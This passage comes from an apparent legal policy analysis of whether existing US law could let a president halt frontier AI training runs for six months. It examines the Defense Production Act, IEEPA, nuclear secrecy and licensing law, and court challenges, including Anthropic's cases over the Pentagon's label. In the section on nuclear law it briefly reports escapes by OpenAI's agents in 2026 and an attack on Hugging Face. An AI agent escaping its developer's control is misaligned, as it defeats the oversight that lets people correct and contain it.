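Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, but let them lapse in October and November 2025. They were next due to expire on September 30, 2026, until Section 2004 of the stopgap spending bill extended them to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 and became law on September 2.

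On December 5, the compulsory powers were six days from expiring, so a six-month halt ordered that day would outlast its legal basis unless Congress renewed them. Congress usually does, and the provision for voluntary agreements never expires. But the labs' lawyers would certainly raise the risk of a lapse, and a rival deciding whether to match an American pause would have to consider it too.

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the powers to September 2031. Its sponsor, Rep. Warren Davidson, also offered it in June as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The proposal would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and delete the words "or appropriate" from the Defense Production Act's main test, so that an order would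 have to be necessary for the national defense.

Neither change would rule out a halt, since a president can declare a national emergency with a signature. One clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) might even help. It would cap control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market at one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days, and a six-month order fits within that limit. However, the bill would keep the main obstacle, which is the two findings about scarcity and defense needs. It would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000, which is still trivial for these companies.

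### IEEPA and the search for a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, underlies most American sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency, he may "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property and many kinds of dealings in it, which is the kind of power a halt needs. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. An order can take effect the day he signs it and last as long as he renews the emergency each year.

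Two conditions tie these powers to foreign affairs. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property.

Whether the first condition is met depends on why the president wants a halt. The threat is at least partly foreign if he fears that Chinese spies will steal the weights of a half-trained model, or that foreign hackers will use the finished one. It is hard to call the threat foreign if he fears that an American model will escape its American developer's control. He could argue that labs take such risks because of the race with China, but by that reasoning almost any problem in a competitive industry would qualify. Courts seldom second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency, so even a weak argument might survive.

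The foreign-interest requirement is more difficult. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Both companies also have foreign employees who own shares and customers worldwide, some of whom have paid in advance. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois on the theory that foreigners had the beneficial interest in them.

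But that was a terrorism case about money allegedly meant for people abroad. SoftBank owns shares in OpenAI, but a shareholder does not ordinarily own the company's computers or its training runs. A customer in Canada has a right to the service she paid for, but no obvious interest in a model that doesn't exist yet. The president could forbid a lab to deal with its foreign employees, but that would only shrink the team running the computation, much as an export letter about weights would.

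The hardware is the best candidate for foreign property. SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, and if it owns part of a data center full of chips, using those chips involves foreign property in a fairly ordinary sense. The president would still have to explain why an emergency order should cover a Japanese company's stake in a Texas data center when Japan is an ally. A lab could also avoid the order by buying out the foreign partner or moving the training run to a site owned entirely by Americans.

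The president could more plausibly use IEEPA to block imports of new chips. Manufacturers in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and blocking imports is a familiar use of the law. This would slow the growth of American computing power over several months without affecting a training run already under way.

The law also exempts "information or informational materials," which keeps presidents from using it to block the import or export of material such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on this exemption when they blocked Trump's IEEPA orders against TikTok. A ban on foreigners reading a chatbot's answers would probably meet the same objection. A ban on training would be less vulnerable to it, because a training run inside the United States neither imports nor exports information, apart from any data it draws from abroad.

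The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, though the ruling only partly matters here. Trump had imposed tariffs under the law's power to "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that regulating something ordinarily means controlling it by rules, not taxing it, and that none of the other verbs in the statute's list gives a power to raise revenue. The dissenters thought it odd that a president could ban an import altogether but not charge a duty on it.

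The Court's holding against the tariffs doesn't forbid a halt, because a halt is a ban rather than a tax, and the dissenters assume in their complaint that the power to ban is intact. The way the Court read the law is more worrying for a president who wants to stop training. He would be using a law about foreign dealings to stop research inside American companies, which no president has done before, and three of the six justices in the majority also invoked the major questions doctrine against the tariffs.

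The government has used IEEPA on AI, but only where money or services crossed a border. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models above 10^25 operations, and an earlier order provided for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The government could use IEEPA to impose the test order quickly and keep it in place for six months, but the order would not reach a developer whose training run used only American property. This makes IEEPA especially weak against a secret run by a small American lab with American investors.

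### The wartime power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. For wires and cables, which carry data center traffic, he must first proclaim a war or a threat of war. For radio stations, a national emergency is enough. A national emergency also lets him close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, but only if they are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Every computer emits such radiation, but a rack of chips isn't suitable as a navigational aid, so he can't use this power to close one.

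If the president proclaimed a threat of war, he could try to cut a data center off from outside networks. Customers would lose access immediately, but a training run whose data is already on site could continue without an outside connection. OpenAI resumed training in October with the internet blocked. To stop the run, the government would have to argue that the cables linking chips inside a building make the whole building a facility for wire communication. The legal definition is broad enough for a lawyer to try this, but a judge would probably see that the order was aimed at computing. Proclaiming a threat of war would also be a strange way to carry out an agreement with China to slow down.

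### Two surveys of the same laws

LawAI put the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA among the most promising existing authorities for overseeing frontier AI, and the Communications Act among the less promising ones. In *Kicking the Tires*, published in May, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the president probably could not force labs to submit models for testing before release. They dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act in two sentences as requiring "stretched interpretations," and found no clear basis for mandatory testing in the Defense Production Act either.

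The two disagree less than this suggests. LawAI looked for any law that might help, deliberately erred toward including too much, and declined to estimate how its proposals would fare in court. Its short answer to whether existing law could support a full tracking and licensing system was "no." It also wrote while Biden's reporting rule was in force and before the tariff decision. Ball and Frazier asked whether one mandate would hold up in court. They left export law off their shortlist, and within six weeks Commerce had used export law to force two models off the market.

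Ball and Frazier's doubts about testing apply even more strongly to a halt under IEEPA and the Communications Act, because a halt is a much bigger imposition. But the wording of the Defense Production Act fits a halt better than a test. Its allocation power expressly covers what companies do with their facilities, while nothing in the Act describes handing over a model for inspection. A president determined to stop training would do best to use section 705 to find the runs and Title I to divert their chips to a real defense task. His legal case would be weak if a lab sued. But some labs have asked for outside limits, and they might not want a judge to lift an order that also bound their rivals.

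## Nuclear secrecy law as a model for AI

Congress wrote export law, the Defense Production Act and IEEPA for other purposes, so a president would have to interpret them broadly to use them against a training run. It wrote the Atomic Energy Act for one new technology, nuclear energy, and removed that technology from private control. The act, which dates from 1946 and took its present form in 1954, limits what people may disclose about nuclear weapons and who may hold the material to make them. Some people who want tighter control of AI would like to copy it.

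### Secret from the moment it exists

American officials normally have to decide to classify information, and they may do so only if the government owns, produces or controls it. A private lab's research is outside that system unless the lab is working for the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, explain that this "born secret" rule covers even an independent discovery by a Princeton undergraduate. They are referring to John Aristotle Phillips, who in 1976 designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified his work.

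The legal term for this information is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that officials have formally removed from the category.

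Anyone who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect, the maximum is ten years and a $50,000 fine. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against someone who is about to break the law.

### Which half stopped private nuclear work

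The Atomic Energy Act has one set of rules for knowledge and another for material and facilities. Quist (2002) recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission in 1946 but kept the Manhattan Project's rigid secrecy. The original bill was fairly liberal about research, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating it, and lawmakers changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information." The 1946 Act also gave the commission ownership of all fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium needed for bombs) and barred companies from owning the plants that produced it.

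In 1954 Congress relaxed both sets of rules because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry. Companies could now own reactors if they had a license, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the new law also let scientists share nuclear research with industry and made declassification easier. The law kept weapons secrecy in place and added weapon "design" to the definition of Restricted Data. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel too, again under license.

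Companies built private reactors after the 1954 law, but Congress had loosened both sets of rules at once, so this doesn't show which set had kept them out. Later cases make the effects of the two easier to distinguish. Phillips had a bomb design but no plutonium, and his design never went beyond a term paper. The government has also classified private research on enriching uranium, including a laser process called SILEX and at least one similar technology, according to the newsletter Secrecy News. SILEX was classified in 2001, but its developers kept working on it in secret, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, approved a plant that would use it. Classification restricted who could learn about the process, but the developers needed the NRC's license to build the plant.

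The rules on material and facilities were therefore the main barrier to private projects at home. Secrecy probably did more to slow foreign governments, which could get their own uranium and didn't need an American license. A government that wants to halt its own labs would learn more from the licensing rules than from the more famous secrecy rules. But the 1954 law isn't an obvious model for a halt. The National Interest (2025) cites it as an example of clear, centralized regulation that encourages commercial development, and recommends the same for AI.

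### *United States v. Progressive*

The main court case on the born-secret rule concerned a magazine article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland said he took everything in the resulting article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," from unclassified sources.

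On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer told them it would publish unless the government promptly got a restraining order. The government sued on March 8 and got the order on March 9.

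Judge Robert Warren replaced this temporary order with a preliminary injunction on March 26 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

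Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that the history described events at least three years old, that its publication threatened little beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute had forbidden it. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. Before issuing it, he offered both sides mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

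The magazine soon returned with evidence that the secret was already out. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which then sat on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. One revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In June the district court refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that an official mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine articles were too speculative to count. The defendants were not allowed to read his classified opinion, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia article.

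The injunction failed because it bound only the magazine, its staff and Morland. Charles Hansen, a private citizen who had been following the case, set out the secret in a letter to a senator. The government got a restraining order to stop *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing the letter, but a newspaper in Madison printed it on September 16. Several other newspapers threatened to print it too. The government dropped both cases, an appeals court vacated the injunction against the magazine, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

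No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret from the moment they arise. Warren's decision doesn't bind other judges, and its reasoning has a gap. The Act applies only to someone with reason to believe that publication will do harm, but the magazine's editors believed it would benefit the country. As Zhang and Henderson read the decision, Warren more or less assumed that the editors had such reason once he had found the information dangerous. An AI lab would be in a worse position than the editors, since several labs have publicly warned that their models might help people build nuclear weapons.

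Zhang and Henderson think that a model would probably violate the Act if it gave a user instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if it had pieced them together from public sources, as Morland did. If the information is in the weights of an open model, the weights might be born secret. The energy secretary or the NRC could subpoena the developer, and the attorney general could seek an injunction before release. This would give the government fairly strong power over the release of some open-weight models, but only weak power over training. The Act punishes people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data, and a lab training a model in private isn't obviously doing any of these. Government lawyers could argue that the lab communicates the data by giving uncleared employees access to the weights, but the lab could then remove the nuclear physics from its training data and continue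 training.

### Patent secrecy and the cryptographers

The government can also silence private inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains the process. The Patent Office screens applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects and passes some of them to defense agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security," the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The government can renew the order every year indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

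The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, puts the number of secrecy orders in effect after fiscal 2025 at 6,543. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 a year earlier. Nearly all of these orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Hansen counts 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025, and Nestor's average for recent years is 15.

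In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, tried to restrain academic cryptographers. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, that researchers might break arms export rules by presenting papers at an upcoming symposium. Martin Hellman of Stanford went ahead, and presented his students' papers himself because the students had more to lose. In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Davida's university protested, the press took up both cases, and the government lifted both orders within months. By 1981 the NSA had settled for asking researchers to submit papers for voluntary review.

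The NSA also failed to contain the most important result of the period. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described their RSA cipher publicly in the summer of 1977 and applied for a patent in December. By then, a secrecy order would have been pointless. Nestor argues that the Invention Secrecy Act relies on inventors filing before they talk, and that changes to patent law since 2013 have made it easier for them to talk first. A frontier AI lab can avoid the Act by never applying for a patent on a training method. Even if it did apply, a secrecy order would forbid the lab from disclosing the method but not from using it in-house.

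### An Atomic Energy Act for AI

Mark and Scher examine how Congress could use nuclear secrecy law as a model for classifying AI research, and how it could license AI development, though they don't specifically endorse prioritizing either. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear physics. They say that no agency can classify AI research this way under current law.

The AI equivalent of Restricted Data would have to include the weights of any model above some threshold and the training methods that make the next model better. The hardest category to define would be capability results, such as a test showing that a model can break into a hardened network. A rival could use that result to identify a successful line of research, but the public could also learn from it that the model is dangerous.

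Everyone who handles this information would need a security clearance, including researchers, the engineers who run the training clusters, outside evaluators, some executives, and cloud company staff with access to the machines. The government takes months to investigate an applicant for a high-level clearance. By 1946 the people who built the bomb had already worked under military security for years, but if Congress made frontier AI research secret tomorrow, most of the people doing it would lose legal access to their own work. This would delay research for a while, but a small cleared crew might continue a training run already under way.

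Security clearances would mainly help protect labs against spies. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) calls for this kind of protection because Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American labs. Better security would not limit how much training a lab could do.

A halt would depend on controlling chips and data centers. The law could treat advanced AI chips as special nuclear material, which only licensed owners may hold, and large data centers as reactors, which need one permit for construction and another for operation. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, about 16,000 H100s can complete 10^26 operations in six months. A licensing threshold of 16,000 H100s would cover even clusters with less than 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at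 the end of 2025. The regulator would have to count linked sites together, or a lab could split a run among several sites below the threshold. It would also need some way to track chips.

Ownership is an important weakness in the comparison with fissile material. The government already owned practically all fissile material when Congress nationalized it in 1946, but private companies own AI chips, and a law confiscating them would require enormous compensation. Licensing would be cheaper than confiscation, and Mark and Scher think it would also be easier to defend against free-speech claims than classifying research.

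### Objections to nuclear-style secrecy

Much of the knowledge is already public, since researchers have published the basic methods for building large language models and Chinese labs release the weights of strong models. Supporters of secrecy can reply that nuclear fission was public knowledge too, and that withholding later results still made a difference. Mark and Scher recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

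Secrecy about the next important training method might similarly delay a rival by a year, but it would not slow the lab that made the discovery. AI secrets are also more tempting to leak and harder to contain than nuclear ones. Hansen's letter was useless without plutonium and a weapons industry, whereas a researcher who hears about a new training method can try it on a small scale with rented chips.

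The labs also employ many foreigners, who would generally not qualify for the highest clearances. The June export order had already barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. A government can make exceptions, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, where Enrico Fermi built the first reactor while still an Italian citizen. But admitting foreigners carries risk. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was spying for the Soviet Union.

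Foreign staff excluded by secrecy rules could continue their work elsewhere, so losing them may not help a government that wants a halt. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, lost his clearance in 1950, returned to China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile program. This seems a serious objection to using secrecy to stop AI, but a much weaker one to licensing, which doesn't require anyone to leave.

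Secrecy could also hide a project that continues. The Manhattan Project was a secret government program, and the commission that replaced it built thousands of weapons under the same secrecy rules. Under a born-secret law for AI, the US government could announce a halt while a cleared team kept training models. An employee could go to prison for revealing this or for publishing the test results that had justified the halt. A foreign government would have good reason to trust such a halt less than one under ordinary law.

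One reply is that nuclear secrecy law still allows outside verification. Mark and Scher point out that officials can declassify Restricted Data to help verify arms-control treaties. International inspectors also account for nuclear material at civilian sites without seeing weapon designs. An AI law could similarly keep weights and methods secret while requiring publication of how many chips each data center has and what they are licensed to do. This is a good answer, but Congress would have to write that openness into the law from the start. By default, the 1954 Act bars the government from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations until effective international safeguards exist.

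### The test order under nuclear law

Existing nuclear law would not authorize the test order. The born-secret rule covers only nuclear information, and data centers do not need NRC licenses. In 1979 the government did get a restraining order in a day, and the restraint lasted six months, as long as the test order requires. But Warren's order stopped a magazine article about a weapon that everyone agreed was catastrophic. In 2025 Mark and Scher doubted that a court would accept speculative AI risks as a reason to suppress research. The escapes by OpenAI's agents in 2026 make the risks less speculative, though an attack on Hugging Face is far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

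An AI statute that copied only the secrecy rules would also fail, because a lab could obey them all and keep training. With licensing rules, the government could probably carry out the order. The NRC can suspend a license immediately when safety requires it, and an AI regulator with the same power could send suspensions to every large data center within 72 hours and keep them in force for six months. The regulator would not need to know about a secret run in advance, as long as it took place in a licensed data center.

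Suspending the whole license would also cut off customers' access. To stop only the training, the regulator would need people or instruments on site that could tell training from inference, much as the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. A developer that had secretly built an unlicensed cluster would escape the suspension, although operating the cluster would have been illegal from the start.

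Congress would have to pass such a law before the emergency. President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. At least one bill on stopping AI systems takes its penalties from nuclear weapons law, but penalties are easier to copy than the licensing system, which needs inspectors, rules and an inventory of chips.

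## What American courts could block

A halted lab could sue even if a statute seemed to authorize the halt. Its lawyers would argue that the president had exceeded his powers and violated the lab's rights to free speech, property and fair procedure. Some of these arguments could end the halt, but others would at most win the lab a hearing or compensation.

### Presidential power

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that an act of Congress or the Constitution must authorize such an order, and that neither authorized Truman's.

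Judges today rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts presidential actions into three categories. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized what he does. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether his action is lawful may depend on circumstances. He has the least power when he goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson thought Truman had done that, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize private property and none of them covered his seizure.

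A president who based the test order on the Defense Production Act would argue that Congress had authorized it. But if a judge read the Act's allocation power more narrowly, citing the Act could weaken the president's case. The Act also restricts government control of the civilian market, and an order that violated this restriction would appear to defy Congress.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is a more encouraging precedent for the president. To free American hostages in Tehran, President Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court found no statute that specifically let a president suspend the lawsuits, but it upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled claims with foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice. A halt agreed with Xi Jinping would also require private companies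 to give something up so that the country could keep an international bargain. But no president has traded away private research like this, so Congress has had no such practice to accept. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also treated claims settlement as a narrow exception and refused to let President George W. Bush make Texas courts obey an international judgment.

*Youngstown* claims can also fail because a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Anthropic brought a *Youngstown* claim in 2026 against President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Dalton* in rejecting the claim, though she agreed with the company on almost everything else (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary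 Judgment*, 2026). Two panels of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, have read *Dalton* as a broad limit on such suits, according to *D.C. Circuit Review* on the legal blog Notice & Comment. Another post on the blog argues that this reading goes well beyond what the Supreme Court decided.

A lab that loses this argument can usually still bring claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. Anthropic won several claims under it. But the 2018 export control law exempts Commerce's decisions from review under that Act, so a lab would have fewer grounds for challenging an export letter.

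### Major questions

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is the leading case on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for the executive's most consequential actions. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act for a plan to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court was suspicious that the agency had found such a large power in an old and obscure provision, especially since Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something similar. It held that the Act's wording was too vague to support the plan.

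The test order would have much the same problem. It would stop the most important work of some of the country's most valuable companies under an allocation power that presidents have hardly used since the Korean War. Rozenshtein notes in the government's favor that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to direct the economy, so it clearly authorized some compulsion. He thinks the doctrine becomes a bigger obstacle the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products, and a training halt is about as far from that as a demand can get.

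Government lawyers would reply that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. That argument weakened in February 2026, when three justices applied the doctrine to emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. A clear statute from Congress would remove the objection.

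### Free speech

In the 1990s, programmers needed an export license to publish strong encryption software online, and two of them sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, a federal appeals court in Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also makes machines do things, and that the government can regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

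Model weights fit this reasoning less well, because a programmer can read source code but nobody can read ideas directly from billions of weights. A lab publishing its weights could at least argue that it was communicating with other researchers. But the test order forbids a computation, not publication, and the lab might run that computation in secret and never show anyone the result.

A lab's best First Amendment argument is that limiting compute can restrict speech, just as rationing ink could silence a newspaper. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption meant that only a few large newspapers paid it. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations likewise affects only a few large developers.

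That comparison works only if a model's output counts as the developer's speech, which courts have not settled. Rozenshtein notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court protected some decisions that platforms make through algorithms, but that several justices doubted how far this protection extends. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's output was speech. The suit was brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. Anthropic's 2026 cases don't settle the question because they concerned the company's public statements, not Claude's answers.

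Even if training is speech, the test order would probably survive. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a ban on burning draft cards, the government may restrict expressive conduct if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. An order based on the number of operations applies regardless of the model's output. The government's case would be harder to make if officials said they feared what the model might produce, such as instructions for making a pathogen. But a judge blocked even a magazine article in *United States v. Progressive*, and a lab could keep publishing and running its existing models throughout a training halt.

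### Property

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. A lab with a good claim that a halt took its property normally couldn't block the halt, but it could sue for compensation afterwards.

The main precedent on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote rules to protect the lake. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It told judges to consider the property's whole life, including the years after the ban, and to weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. It also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special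 skepticism.

A six-month halt is well within that limit, and the lab could still use its chips to serve customers or do smaller training runs. But land is as useful after 32 months as it was before, whereas AI chips go out of date in a few years. A lab could fairly argue that losing six months' use of a chip is much worse than losing six months' use of a vacant lot.

A wartime case helps the government even more. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners and equipment would go to mines producing metals the military needed, and the gold mines stayed closed for most of the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines. By that reasoning, the government would owe little for chips it ordered to sit idle but would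 have to pay for chips it used. This gives a president a financial reason to prefer a ban over diverting chips to defense tasks, although the Defense Production Act gives stronger legal support for diverting them.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, so the government must usually give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away someone's property or liberty. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake without further procedure, and the government's interest in avoiding that procedure.

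The test order is fairly safe from this objection because it covers every developer. Under *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), officials need not give each affected person a hearing when they set a general policy. An unexplained letter to one company, like the one Anthropic got in June, is much more vulnerable. A judge would ask what the emergency was and whether the company could have corrected a factual error if officials had shown it their evidence.

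But winning on this point may not lift the order. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. According to Lin's decision, the appeals court sent the matter back to the Pentagon without canceling the label.

### Anthropic's suits over the "supply chain risk" label

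Two courts have now considered several of these arguments in cases involving a frontier lab, Anthropic. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for whatever lawful purpose it chose. On February 27, Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems.

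Hegseth used two statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked all of these measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions the memo was meant to justify. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government dropped that argument. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them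 in public, and had denied it due process.

The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while the case went on, and on September 25 it upheld it by two votes to one. The 2018 procurement law at issue covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticizes the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for reading that word to include skillful control with no bad motive. On this reading, a company that openly limits how customers may use its product can be a security risk.

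The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion by a small news site, says the judges thought the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections because it needed to act quickly. They agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms.

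The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But they also took opposite views of Hegseth's motive in the same dispute with Anthropic.

Both rulings remained in force in the fall. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed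 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

These cases are an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a halt. The Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and even Lin accepted that it can choose its suppliers. The government has less claim to that freedom when it tells a company what to compute on the company's own machines. But retaliation was one of Anthropic's most successful arguments, and it would hardly work against the test order, which applies equally to the administration's critics and friends.

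### How far judges defer

In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's choice of AI during a war. It added that it does not lightly override the Pentagon on national security. A president who warned that a training run might produce a model able to shut down power grids would ask for the same deference, and might well get it at the first emergency hearing.

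Judges do not always defer to the president, even in wartime. Truman lost although he told the courts that soldiers needed the steel. Judges defer more readily when Congress has authorized the action. Trump's emergency orders against TikTok failed in court, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The statute raised serious free-speech questions, but the president was not acting alone. A training halt under a clear act of Congress would probably survive too. If the government relied on the current Defense Production Act, it might win the early hearings but lose the case.

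### Winning too late

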